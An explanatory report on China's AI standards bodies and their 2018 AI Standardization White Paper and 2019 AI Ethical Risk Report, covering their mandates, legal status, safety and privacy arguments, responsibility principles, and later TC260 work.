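# China's national AI standardization group: its reports on AI ethical risk and safety

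## The standards bodies and the status of their documents

In 2018 and 2019 the organisations that write China's technical standards for artificial intelligence published two reports that deal with the harm AI could do. The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, compiled by the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI, 2018), a government think tank, surveys the whole field and includes a part on safety, ethics and privacy. The *AI Ethical Risk Research Report*, published in the spring of 2019, deals only with ethical risk. Most technical standards cover matters such as file formats, test methods and the definitions of terms. The drafters went further because, as they argued in passages that appear in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), AI can develop only if the public trusts it to do far more good than harm, and it must therefore keep to ethical principles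 that society accepts. According to Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, Chinese officials also felt that they had been absent when others wrote the rules of the global internet, and they wanted a leading part in writing the rules for AI, including those on safety and ethics.

### The mandate of 2017

The standards bodies were also acting on instructions. The most senior of these is *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which the State Council, China's cabinet, completed on 8 July and released on 20 July. The plan is best known for its target of national leadership in a range of AI fields by 2030, but it also emphasizes standards. One of its goals for 2020 was a first set of AI technology standards, and Ding and colleagues counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in it, against 26 of the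 word for "policy".

The State Council wanted research on an overall framework, guided by the principles of security, availability, interoperability and traceability. Standards were then to follow step by step for common AI foundations, interoperability, industrial applications, cybersecurity and privacy. Industry associations were to move faster on standards for particular products, including driverless cars and service robots.

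The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan for the AI industry (2018–2020). The plan called for a system of industry standards on common foundations, interoperability, safety and privacy, and applications. It also called for a system for evaluating AI products, which matters because standards have little effect on products that nobody tests.

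In DigiChina's translation of CESI's quotations from the two plans, neither list of standards includes ethics. The State Council's plan covers ethical norms in a separate passage, next to laws and regulations. CESI drew up its own scheme of AI standards a month after MIIT's plan and included ethics alongside safety, going slightly beyond the wording of both lists.

### Who supervises whom

Authority over AI standards runs from the State Council along two lines. One goes through the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency, to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which has formal authority over national standards in every field. The other goes through MIIT to CESI, also known as the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute, whose staff do much of the drafting. Both lines were involved in the 2018 white paper. CESI was its "compiling unit", a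 department of SAC was its "guidance unit", and MIIT's science and technology department had guided the research behind it.

The standards are written by technical committees, which SAC numbers, and two are relevant here. TC28 covers information technology and is the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint computing committee of the two main international standards organisations. TC260 covers information security and has since replaced that term in its name with cybersecurity. CESI runs the secretariats of both. When the two ethics reports appeared, neither committee had a subcommittee dedicated to AI. TC28 had groups on subjects including speech interfaces and biometric recognition, and the work that CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) credits to TC260 was still mostly about fingerprints and other biometric data.

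SAC approved an AI subcommittee under TC28 on 18 March 2020. Its name, TC28/SC42, follows the number of the international AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and the two are easy to confuse. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) lists the Chinese subcommittee's remit as AI foundations, technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications.

The subcommittee, SC42, was formed after both reports were published. SESEC, a European project that keeps a standardization expert in China, describes a research group on trustworthiness that SC42 set up on 6 August 2020. Its leader came from the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its deputies from Intellifusion, SenseTime and a Qingdao electronics company. The ethical risk report of 2019 is the first achievement listed for the group. The group did not exist in 2019, so it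 cannot have written the report and probably took over the work later. SESEC's page also wrongly gives SC42's parent as the information security committee, which was the name of TC260. The translation of the 2021 white paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, correctly places SC42 under the information technology committee, TC28.

The slip matters because the two committees later divided the subject between them. According to CESI's July 2025 account, TC28 works on the trustworthiness and management of AI, and TC260 works on the security of generative AI and the identification of AI-generated content.

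By then there was a third committee, which MIIT set up in December 2024 to write AI standards for the industries under the ministry rather than national standards, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2025). TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reports that it has 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The ministry's founding proposal, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, includes risk identification and the ethics of science and technology in the committee's scope. It also places the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a rival to CESI in this field, so CESI is no longer the only institute working on the subject.

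### The General Group

Most of these arrangements did not yet exist in January 2018. CESI wrote in the white paper that some areas of AI already had standards, but that these scattered efforts did not form a system. To coordinate this work, SAC founded the National AI Standardization General Group on 18 January 2018, together with an Expert Advisory Group. Synced's *China Aims to Get the Jump on AI Standardization* (2018) reported the two groups and the white paper as a single announcement.

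The fullest account of the founding is a news report by the *21st Century Business Herald*, which a card manufacturer's blog reposted in machine translation as *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process* (2019). It names Zhao Bo, the dean of CESI, as head of the General Group. The deputies came from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University, an institute for instrumentation technology, and a body that the translation calls "HKUST". This is almost certainly the speech-recognition company iFlytek, not the university in Hong Kong, because a vice president of "HKUST" speaks later in the article for "an enterprise in the artificial intelligence industry", and iFlytek's Chinese name begins with the usual abbreviation for a university of science and technology. Pan Yunhe, a member of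 the Chinese Academy of Engineering, chaired the advisory group.

The General Group's job was to draw up China's plans, systems and policies for AI standards, coordinate the technical content of national standards written by different committees, and handle international work. CESI still described the task in much the same terms in 2025. The group's plans included ethics from the start. Wu Wenjun, a deputy head and a professor at Beihang, told the newspaper that basic, technical and ethical standards were all key concerns for the group, and that it would advance research on them together.

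For the 2021 edition of the white paper, the General Group and SC42 were the "guidance units" and CESI was again the "compiling unit". The General Group's guidance does not amount to outside review, because the group's founding head was CESI's own dean and, as CESI states in the text, the institute leads the AI standards system and relies on the group to bring in companies, universities and users.

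Ding and colleagues reproduce the list of 30 organisations behind the 2018 white paper, which includes 21 companies and five universities. Among the companies are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance, SenseTime and iFlytek, as well as the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. The universities are Tsinghua, Peking, Renmin, Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology. The list has no independent civil society groups, whereas in the United States such groups, including the AI Now Institute, were leading the same discussion. An ethics text from this circle is thus the work of officials, engineers, academics and the companies that would be subject to any resulting standard.

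### What each kind of document obliges a company to do

White papers and research reports are not binding on companies. SESEC (2020) observed that the 2018 white paper, though written under SAC's guidance, counted as a professional institute's report rather than a state agency's, and so could serve only as a general reference. For a company, it is useful as early notice of which standards the drafters think are needed.

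Government guidelines on the standards system carry more weight, though mostly for the standards bodies. The Standardization Administration of China and four other agencies, including MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The target was to finish preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and SESEC lists AI ethics among the subjects. Four agencies replaced these guidelines with MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. The 2024 chart has a column for safety and governance in place of the 2020 chart's "security/ethics" column, which had a separate heading for ethics.

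A technical guideline, called a "national guiding technical document" in China and coded GB/Z, gives advice on a subject where practice is still changing too fast for a full standard. Companies can choose whether to follow these guidelines. CESI mentions one on how a company should choose and apply a large AI model. TC260 publishes similar advisory documents under its own name.

Most of China's national AI standards are recommended standards, which have the code GB/T. One example is GB/T 45288, a 2025 standard on large models. China's Standardization Law encourages companies to adopt recommended standards but does not require them to. However, a company that publicly declares that its product meets a recommended standard must ensure that it does, and a contract or regulation can make compliance mandatory.

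In practice, the pressure to follow these standards can be stronger than the law suggests. Ding and colleagues describe such Chinese standards as closer to regulation, because officials can audit companies against them even when they are not formally binding, and because they often fill in the details of a law. Purchasing can add to the pressure. CESI has built a benchmark for large models, lists GB/T 45288 among the related standards, and has used the benchmark to evaluate models from ten organisations, including Alibaba and Baidu. The result is a "whitelist" meant to help state-owned enterprises choose models. This gives developers that hope to sell to China's oil companies or power grids a reason to conform, even though no law requires it.

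Only mandatory national standards, which carry the code GB with no suffix, bind everyone. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet one. The law limits them to matters such as health, safety, national security and the environment, so there are few. One is the standard on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025.

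The two ethics reports rank lowest on this scale. They are good evidence of what the drafters thought could go wrong and which standards they hoped to write, but no evidence of what any company had to do.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) appears in all of these documents and in TC260's name, and English has no single equivalent. A translator's note to CSET's version of the MIIT guidelines gives the usual distinction: safety is protection from accidental harm, security is protection from deliberate harm, and *anquan* covers both.

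The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "security" or "safety", and the choice can change what a sentence seems to be about. DigiChina's translation uses both in the opening paragraph of the white paper's section on risk. It first refers to the public trusting in "the security benefits that AI technologies can bring to humans". Two sentences later, a sentence beginning "In order to ensure safety" requires that AI follow ethical principles. "Security" in the first sentence suggests protection against criminals or hostile states, perhaps through surveillance, while "safety" would suggest machines that do not hurt people by mistake. Using "security" in the later sentence would make a requirement about how technology behaves sound like one meant to protect the state.

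Translators of the same white paper also disagree on what to call a cross-cutting category in its scheme of standards. Ding and colleagues call it "safety and ethics", but it is "security/ethics" in the table of contents of CSET's translation. An English reader of CSET's version could easily think the category is mainly about hacking. The white paper's section on risk is mostly about safety. CESI's main worries there are decisions that nobody foresaw and designers who cannot predict what their product will do. But CESI also warns that people with the right skills can build dangerous AI anywhere and without costly equipment, which is a security concern as well.

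## The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper

CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), the Chinese original of the white paper, has 60 pages of main text, and the section on safety, ethics and privacy fills a little over three of them. CESI and its 29 partner organisations devoted most of the rest to a survey for industry, covering how the main techniques work, what companies sell, which standards exist and which ones China should write next. The appendices add a table of 200 standards and ten company cases. Synced noted that the cases include large-scale face recognition by SenseTime and a crowd-identification system for public security.

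The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper treats machines with human-level intelligence as a distant prospect. It distinguishes "weak" AI, which performs particular tasks without really thinking, from "strong" AI, which would reason and be self-aware, and cites an American expert view that strong AI is at least several decades away. Most of the dangers it describes come from products that were on the market in 2018 or close to it.

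### The argument on safety

CESI considers the most distinctive feature of AI to be that a system can run without human intervention, using the knowledge it has and correcting itself. Once switched on, it makes decisions without further instructions, and some of those decisions may have unexpected results. Even the people who designed and built the product may not have been able to predict the risks.

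CESI then compares AI with nuclear technology, its example of an older threat to public safety. Nuclear technology depends on heavy infrastructure, whereas AI depends on computers and the internet, so people with the right skills can build a dangerous product anywhere at any time. Outsiders cannot follow what an AI program is doing, and the program's spread is hard to control. CESI concludes that regulators need an alternative to the traditional means of control.

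The comparison fits some kinds of AI better than others. In an earlier chapter on chips, CESI explains that training a deep neural network takes enormous computing power, mostly from clusters of specialised chips, while running a finished network takes less. Copying a finished program is cheap, but building the most demanding systems was already expensive in 2018. Regulators could in principle have monitored the chips and data centres. CESI does not discuss this option in its section on safety.

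The 2018 AI Standardization White Paper states that AI must meet ethical requirements. Because a system's initial settings influence how it achieves its goals, those goals must match the interests and ethics of most humans. DigiChina's translation begins the next sentence with "So", which makes AI's ability to make relatively safe decisions in different environments a result of having such goals. The Chinese text has only a comma there, so it could also mean that developers must separately ensure this ability.

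If CESI meant this as a consequence, the argument fails on its own premises. Designers who cannot predict what their product will do also cannot check that its goal is good in situations they have not thought of. For example, almost everyone would approve of a care robot's goal of keeping an old man from falling, but the robot could achieve it perfectly by never letting him out of his chair. A system that corrects itself adds another difficulty, since its initial settings may change.

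If CESI meant a second requirement, it needed to explain how developers could meet it, but the section contains no technical method. It also does not explain how anyone would establish what most humans want, or what would protect everyone else. The proposal does little about deliberate misuse, although the nuclear comparison raises that worry, because someone who wants to build a dangerous system at home is unlikely to consider humanity's interests first.

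CESI instead wants governments to set out in law the rights and duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and end users, so that each has a reason to take care. Because these people may be in different countries, it also wants common international rules. Legal duties can make a company more careful, but they do not give its engineers a method for making a system behave well in untested conditions.

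### Systems that may threaten humans

The white paper comes closest to proposing a technical check in section 4.5, where CESI lists China's needs for AI standards. In the seventh item, CESI writes that AI systems that directly affect human safety and lives may threaten humans, so standardization and other means should be used to regulate and assess these systems before they come into wide use.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, cited this passage in a 2023 report, which is introduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. It thought the wording suggested that CESI saw the threat broadly. This reading is fair regarding the range of systems, because the item is not limited to any one industry or technology.

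The item is weaker evidence that CESI was worried about a threat to the human species. Concordia's translation uses the phrase "the safety of humanity", but the Chinese word *renlei* (人类) can also mean human beings, and a driverless car or a medical robot would fit the description. The preceding sentence in the white paper is about devices that collect personal and biometric data without proper privacy protection. Nothing in the item concerns extinction or machines that escape human control, and CESI thought strong AI was decades away.

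The timing is the more unusual part of the passage. An assessment before wide use would be somewhat like approving a medicine. It would also partly make up for the safety section's lack of a method, since testers can find faults that designers did not foresee. But CESI does not specify who would carry out the assessment, what a system would have to do to pass, or whether failure would keep it off the market.

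### The human interests principle

CESI wants ethical requirements to rest on careful thought and broad agreement among the public, and it sets out two principles for this purpose. Under the human interests principle, the ultimate goal of AI should be human welfare. CESI says this includes respecting human rights, bringing the greatest possible benefit to people and the natural environment, and reducing technical risks and social harm. It asks governments to educate the public about AI ethics and safety and to keep society alert to abuse.

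The white paper's one worked example is a university that uses machine learning to assess applications. The university trains the program on its past decisions, which reflect, intentionally or not, some bias such as discrimination by sex. CESI warns that the program may worsen the bias with each round of calculation, and that the bias could become permanent if it is not corrected.

CESI does not explain how a program could become more biased than the people whose decisions it was trained on, but this can happen when a program always picks the more common past decision. Suppose admissions officers used to accept 60 of every 100 men with a certain exam mark, and 40 of every 100 women with the same mark. A program that uses each applicant's sex and mark to pick the more common decision will accept all of these men, because 60 is more than half, and reject all of these women, because 40 is less.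 If the university adds these results to its records and trains the program again, the next version will be trained on even more lopsided data. A program that accepted men and women in the old proportions would preserve the bias without increasing it, so CESI is right to say only that a program "may" become more biased.

The example also counts against CESI's argument on safety. Most people may share the university's goal of admitting good students, but the harm comes from the data, so good goals are not enough even in a familiar environment with no malicious user. CESI asks for such biases to be corrected but proposes no way to measure them and does not discuss what a fair result would be.

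### The responsibility principle

The other principle, which DigiChina translates as "liability", is that it must be clear who is responsible for an AI system. CESI applies it at two levels, development and use. Developers should be accountable for the technology, and those who put it to use should come under a reasonable system of responsibility and compensation. The rule for development is transparency, and the rule for use is "consistency of rights and responsibilities".

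Transparency means people should know how and why an AI system makes a decision. CESI considers this crucial for deciding who is responsible. If nobody can tell why a neural network rejected a loan application, for instance, it is hard to tell whether the developer, the bank or the data supplier was at fault. The rule also covers the sources of data, since a data set that seems sound may contain hidden prejudice. Developers should also watch for harm that arises when several AI systems work together, which checks on each system alone could miss.

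CESI's own account of the technology shows how difficult this is. In its chapter on machine learning, it says deep learning gave up explainability in pursuit of results, and in section 4.5 it observes that users and developers generally see AI systems as a "black box". To address this, it proposes a standard framework that defines a system's components and what each one does. The framework would help an inspector find the component that made a decision, but it would not explain why a trained network decided as it did.

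The rule for use is meant to balance the public's claims against those of companies. Companies should keep proper records of necessary business data, and their algorithms and commercial applications should be open to supervision and review. In return, they may use intellectual property rights and trade secrets to protect their "core parameters". If this term includes the numbers a neural network learns in training, the exception is large, because those numbers determine what the network does. An inspector could still test the system from outside, but could not examine how it reached its answers.

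CESI writes that business and government had not fully put the rule into practice, because engineers and design teams often ignored ethical questions and the industry was not used to weighing the needs of everyone affected. Companies also protected their trade secrets without giving similar weight to transparency. Several of the large AI companies of the day helped compile the white paper, so this criticism came from inside the industry.

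Later readers have counted the principles differently. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis by MERICS, a German research institute on China, lists three: human interest, liability, and consistency of rights and responsibilities. Ding and colleagues list these three and transparency. The Chinese text numbers only two principles and puts transparency and consistency under responsibility. Four is a reasonable count of everything CESI asks for, but three is harder to defend because it counts consistency as a separate principle and leaves out transparency.

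### Privacy

Privacy law in 2018 relied heavily on consent. A company asked for permission to collect certain information, and the user agreed or refused. CESI argues that AI undermines this arrangement because it can infer facts that nobody disclosed, so users can no longer know the limits of what they have consented to. A program may derive private information from public data, or use one person's online behaviour and relationships to infer things about friends, relatives and colleagues who never consented.

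The White Paper also names the government as a possible source of harm. AI makes it easier for the state to collect and use citizens' data, which can improve public services, but CESI calls for sufficient attention to the danger that departments or individual officials will misuse the data. The warning is notable because a state agency guided the document, but it is brief, and none of the remedies that follow is specific to government.

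Elsewhere, CESI's white paper is enthusiastic about such uses. Its preface, optimistic like many Chinese policy texts of the time, looks forward to AI that can promptly detect changes in collective psychology and improve "social governance". Later data protection rules did little to solve the problem that the white paper warned of in 2018. MERICS found in 2021 that China's emerging rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement.

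CESI proposes four remedies. The law should regulate the collection and use of data directly, even when the user has consented. Developers should have practical standard procedures for protecting the people whose data they use. The law should also cover inferences that go beyond what people agreed to disclose. Finally, CESI suggests exploring "algorithmic agents", programs that would manage a person's data for them, granting access in some situations and refusing it in others.

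Such an agent could spare people the hundreds of consent forms they now accept without reading. But it could not solve the problem that CESI began with, because it controls only the data its owner shares. A company could still infer information about the owner from public records or from what a friend had shared. The agent would also be an AI system making decisions without further instructions, so it would need the same safeguards as any other.

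### From four reasons to 31 urgent standards

After the section on risk, CESI gives four reasons for standardizing AI. It says standards help turn research into products, raise the quality of goods such as smart speakers and service robots, protect users, and keep large companies from locking customers into their own platforms. Only the third reason, protecting users, is mainly about harm, and CESI illustrates it with the leaking of fingerprint data from Apple phones and the "trolley problem", the question of whom a driverless car should hit if it cannot avoid a crash. Its plans for vehicle standards mention terms for driver assistance, levels of automation and the information security of on-board systems, but not the trolley problem.

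Section 4.5, which analyzes needs, follows the same pattern. Safety and ethics are one of eight items. The others are common definitions, system frameworks, grades of machine intelligence, interoperability, product evaluation, key technologies and the needs of particular industries. Ding and colleagues identify another privacy measure among the technical items, a proposal on how neural networks represent and compress data. In the Chinese text, the proposal's purpose is to let users move their data between platforms and to protect their rights over it, which is closer to competition policy than to privacy.

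CESI gives safety and ethics more space in its proposed system of standards, which has five layers, from foundations to applications, and a "security/ethics" category that cuts across them. According to Section 5.2.6, existing standards in this category mostly deal with biometrics, driverless cars, data security and privacy, and few address AI itself. CESI therefore calls for research on risks, ethical design, safety assessment and a reference architecture for AI safety, and for ways to test algorithms and products against safety requirements. Its industry examples are narrower, and include data security in logistics and the misuse of customer data in finance.

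Very little of this appears in the list of standards that CESI considered urgent. The table in section 5.3 has 31 entries, although Ding and colleagues give the number as 23. Seventeen concern key technologies, especially speech interfaces and computer vision, and six concern AI platforms and hardware. The "security" heading, which no longer includes the word "ethics", has one entry: technical requirements for "security situation awareness", a cybersecurity term for monitoring systems and detecting threats. Another entry, under virtual reality, is a safety test for headsets. At most two of the 31 entries concern safety or security, and none concerns ethics.

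The longer table in the appendix is no different. Of its ten standards under "security", six are about the internet of things, two are about cloud computing, one is about biometric identification, and one is the situation-awareness standard again. None of the table's 200 titles mentions ethics or privacy.

CESI's survey of foreign work lists seven projects at IEEE, the international engineers' association, that it could have used as models. They include standards on transparency, algorithmic bias and AI agents for personal data, which correspond closely to CESI's own concerns. CESI probably left such subjects off its urgent list because they were not ready to be standardized. Its rule was to begin with standards that were urgently needed and technically mature, and it warned that ethics and safety standards tend to lag behind technology and cause disagreement. That rule favours subjects that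 engineers can already measure. Five years later, *New report on the state of AI safety in China* still described the country's AI safety standards as mostly concerned with security and robustness.

The white paper ends with five recommendations. The first four are to coordinate the work on standards, strengthen research on core technologies, write the most important standards and build facilities for testing whether products conform. The fifth is to improve the standards, laws and policies on safety, ethics and privacy. This last recommendation repeats the main demands of the section on risk, such as clear responsibility and stronger protection of personal data, but it doesn't name a specific standard, a deadline or an organisation to do the work.

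### Competition and cooperation abroad

Ding and colleagues saw the white paper as a step towards what Chinese officials call the "right to speak" (话语权), or influence over international rules. MERICS also saw it as a sign that the government wanted to use technical standards as a tool of governance at home and abroad.

In the white paper, CESI describes standards as the "commanding heights" of industrial competition. It says China and other countries are starting from roughly the same point and warns that China could lose a good opportunity if it does not move quickly. It also recommends that Chinese companies, universities and research institutes help write international standards to strengthen the country's right to speak.

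The section on safety is more cooperative in tone. CESI notes there that countries have no common rules for AI, and it wants China to work with others on principles and standards that would apply everywhere. A country can want common rules and also want to write them. But CESI uses the phrase "right to speak" in its recommendation on technical matters such as terminology, algorithm models and platforms, not in its discussion of ethics.

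China's first steps in international AI standardization were also mainly technical. In April 2018, a delegation led by CESI vice president Sun Wenlong presented the white paper at the international AI subcommittee's first meeting, in Beijing. According to Ding and colleagues, the Chinese proposals included neural network representation and model compression, which together form one entry on CESI's urgent list. Ding and colleagues expected that China could also come to influence ethical norms, because the subcommittee's parent body wanted the subcommittee to take up social questions such as algorithmic bias. The subcommittee set up a study group on trustworthiness at that meeting, but Liu Yuli, a CESI official, was to lead a different group, on computational approaches.

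## The 2019 report on AI ethical risk

The General Group's report on the ethical risks of AI came out in spring 2019, a little over a year after the white paper. Guo Rui, a law professor at Renmin University in Beijing, led the drafting. This account relies on sources about the report and on Guo's other work. Without the report's text, it is not possible to confirm how the report defined and grouped risks, whether it discussed machines escaping human control, or which standards it proposed.

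### Title, date and authorship

The report goes by two titles. SESEC calls it the "Analysis Report on AI Ethical Risks", which matches the Chinese title 人工智能伦理风险分析报告. A notice on the legal website 民商法律网 (2020) for Guo's book *人工智能的伦理和治理* (*The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) uses the Chinese word for "research" instead of "analysis", and in English calls it the "AI Ethical Risk Research Report". These are almost certainly the same document, since the subject and year match and the notice also names the General Group as publisher.

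Guo's notice and his short biography on Future Forum's page *The Youth Council (Honorary)* both date the report to May 2019. Arcesati's MERICS study *Lofty principles, conflicting interests* (2021) probably dates it to April. Its timeline of Chinese work on AI ethics has an entry for that month, which the General Group's report fits best. May is the safer date because it comes from the lead author's own biography.

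In June 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight principles for governing AI, including fairness, respect for privacy, controllability and shared responsibility. Arcesati calls them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021, a status the General Group's report did not have.

The Chinese text of the book notice credits Guo with writing the part of the 2018 white paper on safety, privacy and ethics. The English text credits him only with taking part in the drafting. If the Chinese version is right, Guo put the human interests and responsibility principles into the white paper before leading the longer study of the same subject. He also headed the General Group's research on social ethics.

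The sources for Guo's role agree, but they probably all draw on a biography that he supplied. Future Forum and the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies' *Rui Guo*, a profile from his later stay at Harvard, use much the same wording as the book notice.

### Guo's argument about machines and ethics

Guo explained his thinking in *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战* ("'Intelligence Plus' should pay more attention to *anquan* challenges"), a Chinese news article of 19 April 2019. The article quotes several specialists and does not mention the report. *Anquan* here means both safety and security, since the article covers both accidents and leaked personal data.

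Guo observes that intelligent machines cannot yet make ethical decisions, although their decisions have ethical consequences. The law normally applies to those able to follow its principles, meaning people and the organisations it treats as persons. But because AI imitates, extends and expands human intelligence, Guo concludes that ethical principles should apply to AI systems too.

If he means that the system itself has duties, the conclusion does not follow. He has just denied that machines can make ethical decisions, and imitating other human abilities does not give them this one. A chess program imitates a human skill very well, but it cannot have duties to its opponent. Making decisions with serious consequences does not give a machine duties either. When a dam could drown a village, the people who build and inspect it have the duty to prevent that.

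Companies are a harder comparison because they have legal duties despite having no minds of their own. Guo, who specialises in corporate law, counts them among the law's ordinary subjects. But a company has directors who can read the law and act on it, and property from which a court can order it to pay damages. An AI system has neither, unless lawmakers give it some equivalent.

Guo's remedy suggests that he meant something more modest. He wants to define rights and duties for developers, manufacturers or service providers, and users, so that self-driving cars and drones can be introduced safely. He gives no duty to the machine. On this reading, an ethical principle describes how a system must behave, and people have the duty to make it behave that way. Similarly, safety rules for lifts set how much weight a lift must hold, and the owner is responsible if the cable breaks.

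Unlike a lift, however, an AI system may do things its developers did not foresee, as the white paper had warned. Careful developers could build a harmful system without breaking any rule about their own conduct, so it makes sense to set requirements for the system's behaviour as well.

The notice for Guo's 2020 book offers a better basis for this than AI's resemblance to human intelligence. It says that AI is now deeply involved in human decisions, either because of the technology itself or because of the role society gives it. A crude scoring program that judges rely on in bail decisions would qualify, even though it is nothing like a human mind.

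### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

In the April 2019 article, Guo asks who is responsible when a driverless car has an accident, but does not work through a case. A hypothetical case shows how far the responsibility principle applies. A driverless taxi is driving along an unlit road at night when a man pulling a handcart crosses in front of it. The taxi does not brake and hits him.

Whether the car should have braked depends partly on a value judgment its engineers made long before. The software can only estimate the probability that a shape ahead is a person, and the engineers choose how high that probability must be before the car makes an emergency stop. Suppose they treat hitting a person as 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and assume that braking always prevents the collision. To minimize expected harm, the car should brake whenever the probability is above 1 in 100.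 If they treat the collision as only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

If the taxi estimated the probability at 5 in 100 and its threshold was 1 in 10, it did what its makers had programmed it to do. This illustrates Guo's premise, because the machine applied an ethical decision that somebody else had made.

The responsibility principle works well in this version of the case. The white paper calls for companies to keep proper records and open their algorithms to review, so an investigator could find both numbers and ask who chose the threshold. That might have been the developer or a taxi company that wanted a smoother ride.

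The case is harder if the taxi's software estimated the probability at only 1 in 1,000 because its training images included very few handcarts at night. No sensible threshold would have saved the man, and the developers may be unable to explain the estimate. Investigators could still alter the car's recording, for instance by brightening the road or replacing the handcart with a bicycle, and replay it to see which changes made the software recognise a person. They would need the company to let them run the software, but not to disclose the "core parameters" that the white paper lets companies keep secret.

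Even a full explanation of the crash may not settle who should pay. The developer used poor data, the manufacturer may have fitted a cheap camera, and the taxi company sent the car down an unlit road. The principle requires clear responsibility but includes no rule for dividing it among parties who each contributed to the accident.

Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University quoted in the same article, sees this difficulty. He lists developers, manufacturers, operators and telecommunications providers among those behind an AI system, and says that after a traffic or medical accident there may be no definite party to hold responsible. He proposes establishing an "agent" (代理人) through whom responsibility and rights can be defined, but the article does not explain who this would be. If the agent were the taxi company, the injured man would at least know whom to sue, and the company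 could then try to recover the money from the developer or manufacturer.

Such an arrangement would also help when nobody is at fault. The taxi could hit someone even if everyone had met their duties, and if compensation depended on proving a breach of duty, the victim would get nothing. A rule that the taxi company must pay whatever the cause would protect the victim, and the company could insure itself against the cost. The white paper calls for a reasonable system of compensation, which could include such a rule, but it doesn't propose one.

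Chinese law had not caught up with these problems in 2019. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor also quoted in the article, said that legislation on the *anquan* problems caused by AI still had a large gap. The official work on driverless cars that Arcesati describes dealt mainly with road tests, driver assistance and data security. These measures can prevent some crashes, but they do not settle who is liable when one happens.

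### Managing ethical risk

Guo's book appeared in August 2020, a little over a year after the General Group's report. The book's table of contents shows how Guo, the report's lead author, approached the subject by then, though not what the report contained. The introduction has a section on the defects of "moral algorithms", followed by one on managing ethical risk. This order suggests that Guo did not expect engineers to solve the problem by programming morality into machines, which would fit his view that machines cannot make ethical decisions.

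Most of the chapters examine the dangers of a particular use of AI. The one on targeted marketing includes a Chinese practice known as "using big data to kill regulars" (大数据杀熟), in which a company uses what it knows about loyal customers to charge them more. Other chapters deal with news recommendation, fraud detection in finance, self-driving cars and sex robots. According to Arcesati, Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly called for work on the risks of specific applications rather than abstract prescriptions.

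Two chapters concern the state and cover predictive policing, facial recognition and the use of AI in courts. The English title of one refers to a "Siren Song in the Ear of Power". The 2018 white paper had only briefly warned about officials misusing data. No chapter is devoted to human-level AI or to machines escaping human control, although the book notice mentions long-term ethical problems.

The last chapter, on risk management, begins with indicators of ethical risk. Unnamed experts in the April 2019 article had also wanted a fairly uniform set of practical indicators before AI entered people's lives on a large scale. For a driverless car, one indicator could be the share of pedestrians it fails to detect at night. It is much harder to measure the effect of news recommendation on a society's diversity, which another section of Guo's book discusses.

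The trustworthiness group later counted the General Group's report among its achievements. SESEC lists a standard on AI risk assessment and management among that group's ongoing projects. The report may have led to the standard, because their subjects are close, but SESEC does not connect them.

Guo also wanted AI companies to set up ethics committees, and his last chapter covers these too. In medicine, Arcesati explains, technology firms developed most of the AI systems, and the existing ethical review committees had no authority over those firms. A committee inside the company could examine a product before it reached a hospital.

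Such a committee may achieve little. Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, set one up in July 2019 to oversee its AI principles and make recommendations to the board. One of the outside experts listed as a member said he had never joined, and Arcesati could not establish whether the committee had changed anything. In the winter of 2020–21, the surveillance research group IPVM published new evidence that Megvii had developed technology to detect Uighur faces. Arcesati notes that the government is often a major customer of companies like Megvii, so a committee that objected to such work could lose the company a lot of business.

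## Later documents from CESI and TC260, 2019 to 2026

After the spring of 2019, TC260, the cybersecurity committee, took over much of the standards work on AI risk. CESI still helped draft the committee's 2023 white paper and 2026 ethics guidelines.

### From white papers to advice for companies

TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* came out in October 2019, a few months after the General Group's report. A working group on big data security had started the project. In the translation by CSET (2019), the preface opens with Xi Jinping's demand that AI be secure, reliable and under control. The white paper lists ethics as a concern alongside national security, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy.

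The recommendations appear in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024). Several repeat the 2018 white paper almost word for word, including the calls for research on ethical design, safety assessment and a reference architecture. The list of priorities changed more. CESI's urgent list in 2018 had almost nothing on the safety of AI itself, whereas TC260 named seven standards to write first, on subjects such as training data security and the trustworthiness of machine-learning models. None of the seven titles mentions ethics, although TC260 separately asked for work on algorithmic discrimination.

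TC260 wanted to prioritize standards based on security incidents. This makes sense for faults that have already caused trouble, such as data leaks, but standards for a rare disaster would come only after it had happened. TC260 partly made up for this by also proposing a catalogue of highly dangerous AI technologies and products, with an early warning system and standards for managing the risks.

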